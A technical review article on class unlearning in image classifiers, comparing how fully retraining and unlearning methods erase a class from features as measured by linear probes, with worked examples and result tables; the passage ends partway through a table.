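# Whether unlearning can erase a class from a model's features more fully than retraining does, and what it costs in accuracy

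## Class unlearning, and how forgetting is measured at the output and in the features

Class unlearning means changing a trained classifier so that it forgets one or more whole classes but still recognises the rest. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The classes it should forget are called the forget classes, and the others are the retained classes. Class unlearning is a branch of machine unlearning, a field that grew up around laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that a model trained on such data may have memorised it, so deleting the database entry is not enough.

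Most deletion requests concern scattered records. A request covers a whole class when one person owns every example in it, which *Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) notes can happen in biometrics. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) describes a service that turns photographs of faces into numerical features and releases them to other firms. The service deletes a person on request, but a firm that holds photographs of that person can train its own classifier on the released features and may still recognise the person. A service might also want to remove a category that its own policy prohibits. The experiments mostly use benchmark pictures of aeroplanes, animals and digits, whose labels make forgetting easy to measure.

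### Retraining as the reference

The obvious way to remove a class is to train a new model from scratch on only the retained classes, so that nothing in it can come from the deleted images. Bourtoule and colleagues based their definition of unlearning on this. Under their definition, a procedure unlearns some data if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained without that data. The definition refers to a distribution because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses ten retrained models as its reference, while many papers use one.

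Retraining a large network for every deletion request takes too much compute. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the compute by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the models whose shards contained deleted data. This helps when deleting single records but does little for a whole class, which normally has images in every shard. Most methods therefore briefly adjust the trained model, and researchers check how close the result is to a retrained one.

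Nearness to a retrained model is flawed as a definition of unlearning. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that one can often replace the training batches that contain a deleted record with other batches that change the weights in almost the same way. Training can then reach the same parameters with or without the record, so a company could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model. They concluded that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm that someone ran. A retrained model is still a useful reference for how a model behaves after honest deletion, and researchers mostly use it that way.

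### Feature extractor, head, and four accuracies

Almost every classifier of this kind has the form

f(x) = W·φ(x) + b.

The feature extractor φ is every layer except the last. It turns the input x into a vector of numbers called features. The head is the last layer, which consists of a matrix W with one row per class and a vector b with one entry per class. A class's score is the dot product of its row of W with the features, plus its entry in b. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

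Output-level forget accuracy is the share of forget-class test inputs that the deployed model classifies correctly. Output-level retain accuracy is the same share for the retained classes. A retrained model has a forget accuracy of 0 because its head has no row for a class absent from its training data.

To measure the features, researchers freeze φ, discard the head, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the features of training images from all classes, including the forget classes, with their true labels. The probe's accuracy on test inputs from the forget classes is the feature-level forget accuracy, or probe recovery, and its accuracy on the other test inputs is the feature-level retain accuracy. Because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, a high score means that φ had already separated the classes. A low score is weaker evidence that the class information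 is gone, because a more flexible classifier might still recover it.

The nearest-class-mean test needs no training. It averages the features of each class, including the forget classes, and assigns each test input to the class with the nearest average. High forget accuracy means that the forgotten images still form their own cluster. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, run a version that computes the averages from only a few labelled examples. They also run a much weaker test, which retrains the head on retained images alone. They expect that test to recover 0% of the forgotten class because the training data contains no forget-class labels, so passing it reveals almost nothing about the features.

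Papers define success at the feature level differently. *Forgotten but Recognizable* defines it as knowledge deletion, which means that no newly trained classifier should be able to recognise the forget classes from the features. In practice, that classifier is a linear probe over all the classes. *SCOPE* (2026) counts the features as cleared when no linear probe can tell the K forget classes from one another better than chance, which is 1/K. With a single forget class, chance is 100%, so every model meets this criterion.

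### Neural collapse and a three-class example

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a pattern called neural collapse in networks that keep training after they stop making errors on the training data. They found it across seven image datasets and three families of network. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C−1). The rows of the head line up with the means, and the head comes to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

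For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In this example, the means are at (1, 0), (−1/2, 0.87) and (−1/2, −0.87), every image is exactly at its class's mean, the three rows of W equal those points, and b is zero. The scores, up to rounding, are as follows.

| Input from | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
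| Class 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Class 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Class 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The model classifies every image correctly. Deleting the third row leaves class 1 and class 2 as the only possible answers. Images of those classes still score 1 for the correct class and −1/2 for the other. Images of class 3 score −1/2 for both, so the model assigns them to one or the other. Output-level forget accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, and output-level retain accuracy stays at 100%.

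In a network that separates the classes less cleanly, the deletion can even raise retain accuracy. Suppose an atypical image of class 1 has features (0.1, −0.6). Its three scores are 0.10, −0.57 and 0.47, so the original model wrongly predicts class 3. Without the third row, the model correctly predicts class 1. A retained image that the model already classified correctly stays correct, because the deletion removes only a score that was lower than the true class's score.

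The features have not changed, so every feature-level measure gives the same result for class 3 as before. A new probe separates all three classes perfectly, and the old head would work as that probe. The nearest-class-mean test also gives 100% accuracy, since each image is at distance 0 from its own class mean and about 1.73 from the other two.

This works only if the class is removed from the options the model can choose. Overwriting the third row with zeros is not enough, because class 3 then scores 0 on every input. On images of class 3, the other two classes each score −1/2, so the model still classifies those images correctly.

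In 2020, Baumhauer and colleagues used deletion of the output unit as a baseline, which they called naive unlearning. They also distinguished strong unlearning, in which the model's parameters look as if it had never seen the class, from weak unlearning, in which only its outputs do. Their own method aimed for the weak form because they thought the strong one might be out of reach. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han got a similar effect to deletion on real networks by briefly retraining only the head on a small sample of retained images. Forget accuracy fell to 0.0% on three standard image collections, from 92.9% on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 76.8% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred) and 51.2% on Tiny-ImageNet (two hundred). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the result also looked better than the retrained model under a membership inference attack, which tries to guess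 from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data. The feature extractor remained unchanged throughout. *FG-OrIU* (2026) reports that after the forget-class part of a head was blanked, training a new head on the frozen features easily recovered the forgotten classes.

### Output scores cannot prove that features have forgotten

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proved that no output test can catch such tricks. The proof covers any score that depends only on the map from inputs to class scores, including forget and retain accuracy, any attack that queries the model, and any measure of distance from a retrained model's outputs.

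The proof is a construction. Take any model g, for instance a perfectly retrained one, with features φ_g and head W_g. Take the original model's features φ_f, which still hold the forgotten class. Build a third model whose feature vector is the two laid end to end, [φ_g(x), φ_f(x)], and whose head is [W_g, 0], so that the second half of the vector meets only zero weights. This model gives the same scores as g on every input, and any output test must grade the two alike. Yet a probe on its features can put its weights on the second half and do whatever a probe on the original model could do. (The guarantee concerns the best possible probe. One fitted to a limited sample may do slightly worse with the extra features in the way.)

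Some months earlier, Yong and colleagues had proved the narrower result that a model can match a retrained model's outputs on the whole dataset and still have different features. Both results show only that such models can exist. The padded network is artificial, and anyone who looked at its architecture would notice the spare features. The proposition also assumes that a developer is free to add features. If the features are known and fixed, and a simple regression formula gives the head, enough outputs determine the head. The argument matters in practice because the same proposition covers deleting the output unit, which needs no padding.

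Measurements also show that models with similar output accuracy can have different features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fourteen methods to make small networks forget the digit 3. Almost all of them, including deletion of the output unit, brought forget accuracy to 0.6% or less, so the methods could be ranked only by probes. After deletion of the output unit, every probe stayed at its original value. Yong and colleagues compared features on CIFAR-10, using an index that equals 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry. On the forgotten images, a separately retrained model scored 0.800 against their ten reference models. SCRUB, a widely used method that trains the model's outputs on the forget class to differ from the original model's, scored 0.517, although its output-level accuracies of 0.00% and 98.98% were about as good as retraining's.

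### The proposed trade-off

Neither of these comparisons tests whether retraining itself removes the class from the features. Retraining removes all influence of the deleted images, but a probe can still recognise the missing class from a retrained model's features, and Cai and colleagues conclude that retraining fails at knowledge deletion. The usual explanation is transferability, meaning how well features learned for one task work for classes or tasks that the model never trained on. For example, features that distinguish cats from horses will also partly distinguish dogs from both.

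Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that if the reference model keeps transferable features, there may be a trade-off between accuracy at the output and forgetting in the features. A method could then outperform retraining by "performing worse on output level metrics while being less transferable". They offered this as a possibility, supported by some experiments, and left characterising the trade-off to future work.

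"Worse" here could mean that a method is less useful, because it classifies fewer retained images correctly than the retrained model does. It could also mean that the method fails to forget at the output, because it still classifies some forget-class images correctly, while the retrained model classifies none of them correctly. A method could have either problem without the other.

A method erases a class from the features more fully than retraining if its feature-level forget accuracy is lower than the retrained model's. The probe must be the same for both models, because its training data and flexibility affect the result. The comparison also needs both retain accuracies, because ruining a network also lowers its forget accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a probe on a network with random weights correctly classified only 4.61% of the forget-class images. Output-level retain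 accuracy shows what users of the deployed model lose, and feature-level retain accuracy shows how useful its features remain to anyone who builds on them.

Whether a lower probe score is better depends on the goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat a score far below that of retrained models as a fault, which they call over-unlearning, meaning that the method erases more than retraining would. The face service, which wants nobody to recognise the deleted person, would aim for that same score.

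## What a probe finds in a model retrained without the class

Gao and colleagues retrained networks without the forget classes, then fitted a linear probe to each network's features. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the deeper ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every retrained model had an output-level forget accuracy of 0%, but the probes still recognised between 30% and 85% of the forgotten test images. The figures below are percentages averaged over five to ten choices of forget classes.

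| Forget classes | Original model: probe, forget | Retrained: probe, forget | Retrained: nearest class mean, forget | Retrained: output, retain | Retrained: probe, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 47.06 | 94.74 | 90.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 37.07 | 95.37 | 85.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 70.40 | 76.01 | 74.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 43.18 | 76.50 | 69.34 |
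| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.80 | 46.40 | 71.20 | 66.52 | 65.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 44.30 | 66.38 | 65.21 |

Probe recovery is lower on every dataset when more classes are removed. On CIFAR-100 this is partly because the larger deletions also remove the classes most similar to each deleted class. Gao and colleagues removed ten classes at a time, made up of two of the dataset's own groups of similar classes. One set contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves together with camels, cattle, chimpanzees, elephants and kangaroos. If only bears are removed, the retrained model still has to learn what separates a wolf from a lion, and much of that probably helps with recognizing bears. If all ten are removed, the model has less need to learn such differences, and the probe must also tell the ten from one another.

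The probe can predict more classes than the retrained head, so it assigns some retained images to a forgotten class and retain accuracy drops. With three forget classes on CIFAR-10, the drop is almost ten points. The extra classes alone do not explain this loss, because a probe on the original model predicts the same ten classes and still has a retain accuracy of 94.03%.

When one class is forgotten on CIFAR-100, the probe recognises more forgotten images in the retrained model (85.20%) than in the original (75.00%), which is odd because only the original trained on them. The standard deviations, 5.89 and 11.64 points, describe the spread over five choices of forget class, not over repeated training runs, and each class has only 100 test images. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

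Results from Cai and colleagues show some sign of the same pattern. They score each network by the harmonic mean of the probe's accuracy on retained classes and the share of forgotten images it gets wrong. With one forget class, retrained networks scored lower than the originals on CIFAR-100 (29.93 against 43.75) and Tiny-ImageNet (37.48 against 44.45), which almost certainly means that the probe correctly classified more of the forgotten images. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, retrained networks scored higher (34.89 against 11.47). Each figure is an average over three choices of forget class, and scores vary widely between them.

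Part of the explanation may be that forget accuracy counts only images of the forgotten class, so a probe that assigns that label too often scores well on it and loses a little accuracy on the other classes. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, the probe on the retrained model correctly classified about ten more of the 100 forgotten test images and about 44 fewer of the 9,900 retained ones.

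### More accurate models give up more of the forgotten class

Cai and colleagues measured recovery from retrained networks in 66 settings that varied the dataset, network and number of forget classes. For a given number of forget classes, recovery was higher where the original model's features gave higher accuracy on the retained classes. The comparison across datasets is weak evidence by itself, because classes that are easy to tell apart would raise both recovery and retain accuracy. But recovery also rose with retain accuracy over the epochs of retraining on a single dataset.

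How much a probe recovers depends on more than the model's accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' results, the retrained CIFAR-10 model classifies retained images far more accurately than the retrained CIFAR-100 model (94.74% against 76.01%), but the probe recovers less from the CIFAR-10 model. The CIFAR-100 model probably learned more varied features because it had to separate 99 classes instead of nine.

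The information a probe recovers depends on training. In Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, probe recovery was 75.50% from a retrained ResNet-18 and 4.61% from one with random weights, where guessing would give 1%. An untrained network preserves a little information about colour and texture, and the remaining 71 points come from training on other classes.

Retraining removed more in tasks that label parts of an image. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, Cai and colleagues chose five kinds to forget and trained new classifiers on the original and retrained features. For a network that outlines objects, the overlap between predicted and true regions of the forgotten kinds fell from 67.56% with the original features to 42.26% with the retrained ones. For a network that draws boxes around objects, average precision on the forgotten kinds fell from 63.38%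 to 40.11%.

At the other extreme are systems built on a frozen backbone, a large feature extractor that someone else trained and that the developer never changes. Retraining such a system refits only its head, so the features and every probe result stay the same. Cai and colleagues tested this with a face-recognition backbone and a head for 100 people. They retrained the head without one person, and the probe recognised 98.89% of that person's test photographs both before and after.

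Over 21 classification settings, mean recovery was only slightly lower from the retrained models (78.44%) than from the original ones (80.11%), but 12 of those settings use frozen backbones, where the difference is zero by construction. Over the other nine, retraining lowered recovery by about four points.

Gao and colleagues' experiments with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have a related problem. Their retrained transformer started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then trained only on the retained images. With one forget class on CIFAR-10, the probe recovered 97.71%, compared with 98.17% for the original model. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, ships and aircraft, and Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of it. The retrained transformer therefore can't be treated as a model that has never seen the deleted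 category, even though it never trained on the deleted CIFAR-10 images.

### Why an unseen class remains separable

A variant of the earlier three-class example shows how transferability can make an unseen class recognisable. Suppose a model has trained on three retained classes until their features lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the rows of its head equal those corners. Images of a fourth, forgotten class partly resemble the retained classes, so their features lie between the corners. An image halfway between class 1 and class 2 scores 1/4 for each and −1/2 for class 3, so the deployed head can only output class 1 or class 2.

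A fourth row of zeros with a bias of 1/2 gives the fourth class a score of 1/2 on every input. Images of the retained classes still score 1 for their own class, so they keep the right label, while the probe assigns the halfway image to the fourth class. The probe relies on the retained classes being so well separated that an image without a strong match stands out, so it needs no feature specific to the forgotten class.

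In real networks, retrained features still seem to separate forgotten images from retained ones. Cai and colleagues trained detectors to predict whether an image came from any forgotten class, without identifying which one. On CIFAR-100 with 20 forget classes, a detector on the retrained features ranked a random forgotten image above a random retained one 89.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% on the original features and 50% by chance. Identifying the class also requires the features to separate the forgotten classes from one another. This stronger requirement is consistent with the lower recovery for larger deletions.

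The forgotten class does form a less distinct cluster after retraining. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati and colleagues computed a silhouette score for each forgotten class on CIFAR-10. The score compares an image's distance from its own class with its distance from the nearest other class. It is close to 1 for a tight, isolated cluster and negative when images lie nearer to another class than to their own. The average over ten classes was 0.66 in the original models and −0.09 in the retrained ones. Only the frog class stayed above zero, at 0.02.

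A looser cluster lowers the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean test more than that of a trained probe. Suppose the forgotten images in the example scatter evenly around the triangle, so their mean is at its centre. The nearest-class-mean rule then gives the same answers as the fourth row of zeros with its bias fixed at 1/2. A forgotten image 70% of the way from class 2 to class 1 scores 0.55 for class 1, so the rule assigns it to class 1. A trained probe can raise the bias to 0.7, which classifies this image correctly and still classifies every retained image correctly, since each scores 1 for its own class. This may be why, in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with one forget class, the probe recovers 77.35% and the nearest-class-mean test only 47.06%.

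On Tiny-ImageNet the order is reversed, with the probe recognising 46.40% of the forgotten images and the nearest-class-mean rule 71.20%. The nearest-class-mean rule is also a linear classifier. Choosing the smallest distance from φ(x) to a class mean μ is the same as choosing the largest value of μ·φ(x) − ‖μ‖²/2, since ‖φ(x)‖² is equal for all classes. The probe is trained to fit all 200 classes at once, and the forgotten class makes up only half a percent of the data. Its overall accuracy was higher, at roughly 66% against 64%. Someone who cared only about the forgotten class could therefore recover more than the probe's score suggests, even without a more flexible classifier.

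### The baseline depends on the probe

Three groups have measured the same basic case, a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class. Their results range from 45% to 92%.

| | Yong and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Habbati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe recovery from the retrained model | 45.14% | 77.35% | 91.8% |
| Forget class | Aeroplane | Average over all ten | Average over all ten |
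| Retraining | 50 epochs, from CIFAR-100 weights | Up to 200 epochs, from scratch | 40 epochs, from scratch |
| Probe | 10 epochs of gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | Length and learning rate not stated | Logistic regression |

The choice of class cannot explain the difference between the first two results. Gao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.55 points over the ten classes. Given that spread and their average, every class, including aeroplanes, must have scored at least 63% in their experiment.

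Gao and colleagues scored test images, while Yong and colleagues scored the forget set, which they define as part of the training data. Their probe had already trained on those images with the correct labels, which should raise its score. Their networks also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so they were not strictly retrained from scratch. The extra classes should make the features more general, which should also raise recovery. Neither difference explains why Yong and colleagues' score was lower.

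The remaining possible causes are the training of the networks and of the probe. Fifty epochs is a shorter run than Gao and colleagues used, but the model still classified 98.74% of retained images correctly, so it was hardly undertrained. The probe seems the more likely cause. Its schedule of ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 is short and cautious, but it is enough when the classes form tight, distant clusters, because almost any sensible boundary then separates them. The same probe reached 98.20% on the forgotten class in the original model and 98.26% on the retained classes in the retrained one. In a retrained model, the forgotten class forms a loose cluster close to its neighbours, so the boundary must be placed more precisely, and a short run may stop too early. If so, a short probe makes retraining appear to erase the class more fully than it does. Training a short and a long probe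 on the same retrained network would test this directly.

Habbati and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they applied two very different classifiers to retrained networks. Logistic regression on all classes recovered 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. A nearest-class-mean test with five labelled examples of the forgotten class recovered 41.5% and 25.5%, compared with 25.5% and 22.4% for an untrained network. By the five-example test, then, a retrained CIFAR-100 model retains almost nothing of the class. But its logistic-regression score is only about five points below the level they report for models whose features separate the class as well as the original's did, which suggests that it retains nearly everything. They warn that the five-example test is noisy on CIFAR-100 and rely on the regression there.

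A more flexible probe raises the baseline a little further. Across Cai and colleagues' 21 settings, a small neural network recovered an average of 80.94% from retrained models, compared with 78.44% for the linear probe. They chose each probe's hyperparameters on one half of the test images and reported results on the other half, which guards against a badly tuned probe.

These baselines differ so much that a method with 60% probe recovery on CIFAR-10 would be 17 points better than retraining by Gao and colleagues' figure and 15 points worse by Yong and colleagues'.

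### Removing influence and deleting knowledge

Retraining still does what it is meant to do, which is to remove the influence of the deleted images. A probe can recognise the class because it is given labelled images of it, which the retrained model never had. Those images contain the information that distinguishes the class, and the feature extractor only has to preserve it. Probe recovery can therefore be high even when the model retains no information about the deleted data.

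Cai and colleagues judge retraining a failure by the standard of knowledge deletion, which is a different goal from removing the influence of particular data. If the face backbone never trained on a person's photographs, refitting the head without them leaves a system that those photographs have not influenced. A firm with its own pictures of the person can still use the system to recognise them almost every time, because face-recognition networks are meant to work on people who were not in their training data.

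For knowledge deletion, a retrained model does not set a lower limit on recovery. Retraining optimises accuracy on the retained classes and does not control where the features of forgotten images fall. A method with access to the forgotten images can control where their features fall. In the triangle example, suppose an extractor sends the images of the fourth class to the three corners in equal shares. If all classes are the same size, retained images outnumber forgotten ones three to one at each corner, so the most accurate probe gives every image there that corner's retained label. Feature-level forget accuracy is then 0%, and feature-level retain accuracy is still 100%.

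ERASE, the method Cai and colleagues propose, edits features in a similar way. The example has no trade-off because it assumes the extractor can identify the forgotten images perfectly. When some retained images look like forgotten ones, an extractor that moves the forgotten images will also move some of the retained ones.

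## The study that proposed the trade-off: standard methods and a class-mean classifier

Gao and colleagues also measured how far seven existing unlearning methods remove a class from the features, using the same datasets, networks and forget classes as for the retrained models described above. Each method started from a model trained on all the classes for up to 300 epochs, and most then adjusted it for only three epochs.

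### The seven methods

All but one of the methods continue training, usually with a changed loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and the usual one is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Fine-tuning keeps the usual loss but trains only on the retained images. NegGrad+ also trains on the forgotten images but reverses the sign of their loss, so training raises the loss on those images while lowering it on the retained ones.

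The random-label method gives each forgotten image x a random wrong label ỹ and minimises

(average of ℓ(f(x), ỹ) over forgotten images) + λ · (average of ℓ(f(x), y) over retained images),

where ℓ is the usual loss, y is the true label and λ sets the weight of the retained images. SalUn minimises the same sum but updates only the weights to which the loss on the forgotten images is most sensitive.

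SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on retained images and differ from them on forgotten ones. UNSIR first generates noise that maximizes the loss for the forgotten class and trains the model on that noise together with some retained images, which damages it. It then repairs the model by training on retained images alone.

The last method, SVD, is named after singular value decomposition and involves no training. It records the network's internal activations on retained and forgotten images, estimates the main directions of each set, and edits the weights to suppress the directions that distinguish the forgotten class.

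### Ten of 42 results fall below retraining

Most of the methods look successful when judged by the model's outputs, with forget accuracy at or near zero. The main exception is fine-tuning, which leaves forget accuracy between 38% and 65%. SVD works for single classes but leaves 56% to 59% when removing several. The table gives probe recovery in percent, with figures below the retrained model's in bold.

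| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 | CIFAR-100, 1 | CIFAR-100, 10 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| Original | 94.02 | 94.00 | **75.00** | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.71 | 90.44 | **73.80** | 74.50 | 56.00 | 63.82 |
| NegGrad+ | **67.09** | 73.91 | **67.20** | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |
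| Random labels | 92.49 | 90.25 | **79.00** | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 89.63 | **77.80** | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |
| SVD | **61.80** | 83.58 | **67.00** | 74.08 | 60.40 | 63.64 |
| SCRUB | **74.79** | 78.23 | **72.40** | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 70.59 | **73.60** | 67.64 | 61.20 | 61.10 |

Of the seven methods' 42 results, ten are below retraining. Seven of those ten are in the column for one CIFAR-100 class, where the original model is also below retraining before any unlearning. A method can score below retraining there without forgetting anything, so those seven results don't show whether it erased the class.

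The other three come from removing one CIFAR-10 class. SCRUB's lead of 2.6 points is small compared with its standard deviation of 8 points across the ten classes, so it could be chance. The leads of NegGrad+ (10 points) and SVD (16 points) are too large to be chance.

Gao and colleagues use NegGrad+ on this task as their example of a method that forgets more than retraining in exchange for some accuracy. Its output-level retain accuracy is 92.85%, compared with 94.74% for the retrained model. But the result depends on the test, because under the nearest-class-mean rule NegGrad+ leaves more of the class recognisable than retraining does (52.00% against 47.06%). SVD is the better example, because it scores lower than retraining on both the probe and the nearest-class-mean rule (34.54% on the latter). Its feature-level retain accuracy is within 0.1 points of the retrained model's, and its output-level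 retain accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

Neither method repeats this result with three CIFAR-10 classes, where NegGrad+ leaves 73.91% and SVD leaves 83.58%, compared with 67.33% for retraining. Gao and colleagues call such cases rare.

In a later comparison with similar results, Cai and colleagues applied their own probe to fine-tuning, random labels, SalUn and several other weight-changing methods. These either left the forget classes recognisable or damaged the retained ones too. With 20 forget classes on CIFAR-100, the probe recovered 70.59% after SalUn and 39.48% after random labels. But after random labels, feature-level retain accuracy was only 57.54%, compared with 71.23% after SalUn, and the deployed model's retain accuracy fell to 52.33%.

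### Why the head can hide a class that the features still hold

Neural collapse aligns each row of the classifier head with the mean feature of its class. Gao and colleagues checked whether this alignment persists after unlearning. They scaled each row and each centred class mean to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, the distance stayed about the same for retained classes but grew for the forgotten class, a pattern they call feature–classifier misalignment.

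They also proved that an ideal collapsed network has to end up this way if NegGrad trains only its head. Suppose there are C classes with means μ₁ to μ_C, and the class to forget is class k. The means stay fixed, and they sum to zero because they spread evenly around their centre. The loss is then

(average loss on the retained means) − (loss on μ_k) + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

where the last term is the usual penalty on large weights, and λ is now the strength of that penalty. Training settles where the gradient is zero. For the forgotten class's row w_k, this gives

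λw_k = −(1 − p)μ_k − (q/(C−1)) · (sum of the retained means).

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to class k on the forgotten images, and q is the probability it assigns to class k on retained images, which by symmetry is the same for every retained class. The first term comes from the reversed loss, which pushes the row away from its own class's mean. The second comes from ordinary training on the retained images, which pushes the row away from the means of the retained classes.

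Because all the means sum to zero, the retained means sum to −μ_k, and the equation becomes

λw_k = −(1 − p − q/(C−1))μ_k.

After unlearning, p and q are small, so the bracket is positive and the row points directly opposite μ_k. A similar calculation shows that each retained row becomes a sum of positive multiples of its own class mean and μ_k. The retained classes therefore score higher on the forgotten images, which further raises the loss on those images.

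In the three-class triangle, suppose the row for class 3 becomes −0.5μ₃ and the other two rows become 0.8μ₁ + 0.2μ₃ and 0.8μ₂ + 0.2μ₃. An image of class 3 then scores −0.5 for class 3 and −0.2 for each of the others, so the model never labels it correctly. An image of class 1 scores 0.7 for class 1, −0.5 for class 2 and 0.25 for class 3, so the model still classifies it correctly. The features have not changed, so a probe can still detect class 3.

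The proposition assumes that the features stay fixed, and the evidence for this comes from experiments. When Gao and colleagues used random labels to make a model forget aeroplanes, output-level forget accuracy dropped to zero within the first few iterations, but probe recovery barely changed during the whole run.

One reason may be that the training signal hardly reaches the earlier layers. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss on the forgotten class in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the head and the last two of the network's four blocks held about 92% of the gradient's squared norm, and about 99% for the random-label loss. The early layers barely changed during unlearning.

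In the same experiments, SalUn's choice of weights made little difference. Habbati and colleagues compared it with a random choice of the same number of weights and with no restriction. On CIFAR-10, the three versions differed by at most 0.2 points in probe recovery. The weights SalUn selected for one class overlapped with those for other classes about as much as with weights selected from retained images. This fits the near-identical results for SalUn and random labels in the table above.

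They also tried freezing the last block and the head, so that only earlier layers could change. The model still stopped predicting the forgotten class, and the class remained linearly separable. Turning the class's row in the head is therefore one way to hide a class, but the features can also move out of alignment with a fixed head and still form a cluster that a new probe can find.

### Training only the head

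If unlearning mostly changes the head, then training the head alone should do about as well at the output. Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by running each method with the feature extractor frozen. Excluding fine-tuning, output-level retain accuracy was higher with the frozen extractor than with the full version of the same method in 21 of 24 comparisons (six methods in four settings). When UNSIR unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, for example, freezing the extractor raised retain accuracy from 91.84% to 94.48%, with a forget accuracy of 0.00%.

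Forget accuracy was usually similar too, although it was up to 5% in a few head-only runs where the full method had reduced it to almost zero. SVD failed on several classes in both versions. Fine-tuning improved most, with forget accuracy in these four settings falling from 48–65% when it was applied to the whole model to zero when it was applied to the head alone.

Two other groups reached the same conclusion with even smaller changes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, changed only the forgotten class's entry in the vector b. Subtracting 15 from it took 0.018 seconds on CIFAR-10, cut forget accuracy from 93.20% to 0.00% and raised retain accuracy from 95.53% to 96.14%. They also explain why training on retained images alone tends to suppress a missing class. When a class has no examples, the gradient of its entry in b is the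 average probability the model gives that class, which is always positive, so every step lowers the entry. An attacker who can read the head could identify the removed class by its unusually low entry.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, trained only the last layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class blocked. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Under a membership inference attack, the resulting model was closer to a retrained model than were those produced by the five standard methods they tested. In their two-dimensional plots of the features, the forgotten class looked much the same after random labels and SalUn as it did in the original model. After gradient ascent, the reversed loss that NegGrad+ uses, it was scattered much as in the retrained model. Such plots distort distances, so they only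 weakly support the finding that probes recover less of the forgotten class after NegGrad+.

### A head that follows the features

Gao and colleagues therefore adopted the class-mean features (CMF) classifier, a head that cannot turn away from a class's features by itself. Jiang and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to reduce the number of weights a network has to train. It can replace the ordinary head in any unlearning method that works by training.

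1. Compute the mean feature of every class, including the forgotten one, from the training images and their true labels.
2. Subtract the common centre from each mean, scale the result to length 1, and use it as that class's row in the head.
3. Freeze the head and train the feature extractor for one epoch with the chosen method's loss.
4. Recompute the head from the new features, and repeat.

Under this procedure, moving the whole forgotten cluster helps only until the row is recomputed, because the new row points to the cluster's new position and the model recognises the class again. To keep forget accuracy low, the extractor has to spread out the forgotten images so that many of them lie closer to a retained class's mean than to their own. This is roughly what happens in the earlier example, where an extractor sends the forgotten images to the corners of the triangle.

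The next table gives probe recovery (%) with the CMF head. Figures below retraining are in bold. SVD and fine-tuning are absent because Gao and colleagues did not combine them with the CMF head.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 | CIFAR-100, 1 | CIFAR-100, 10 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
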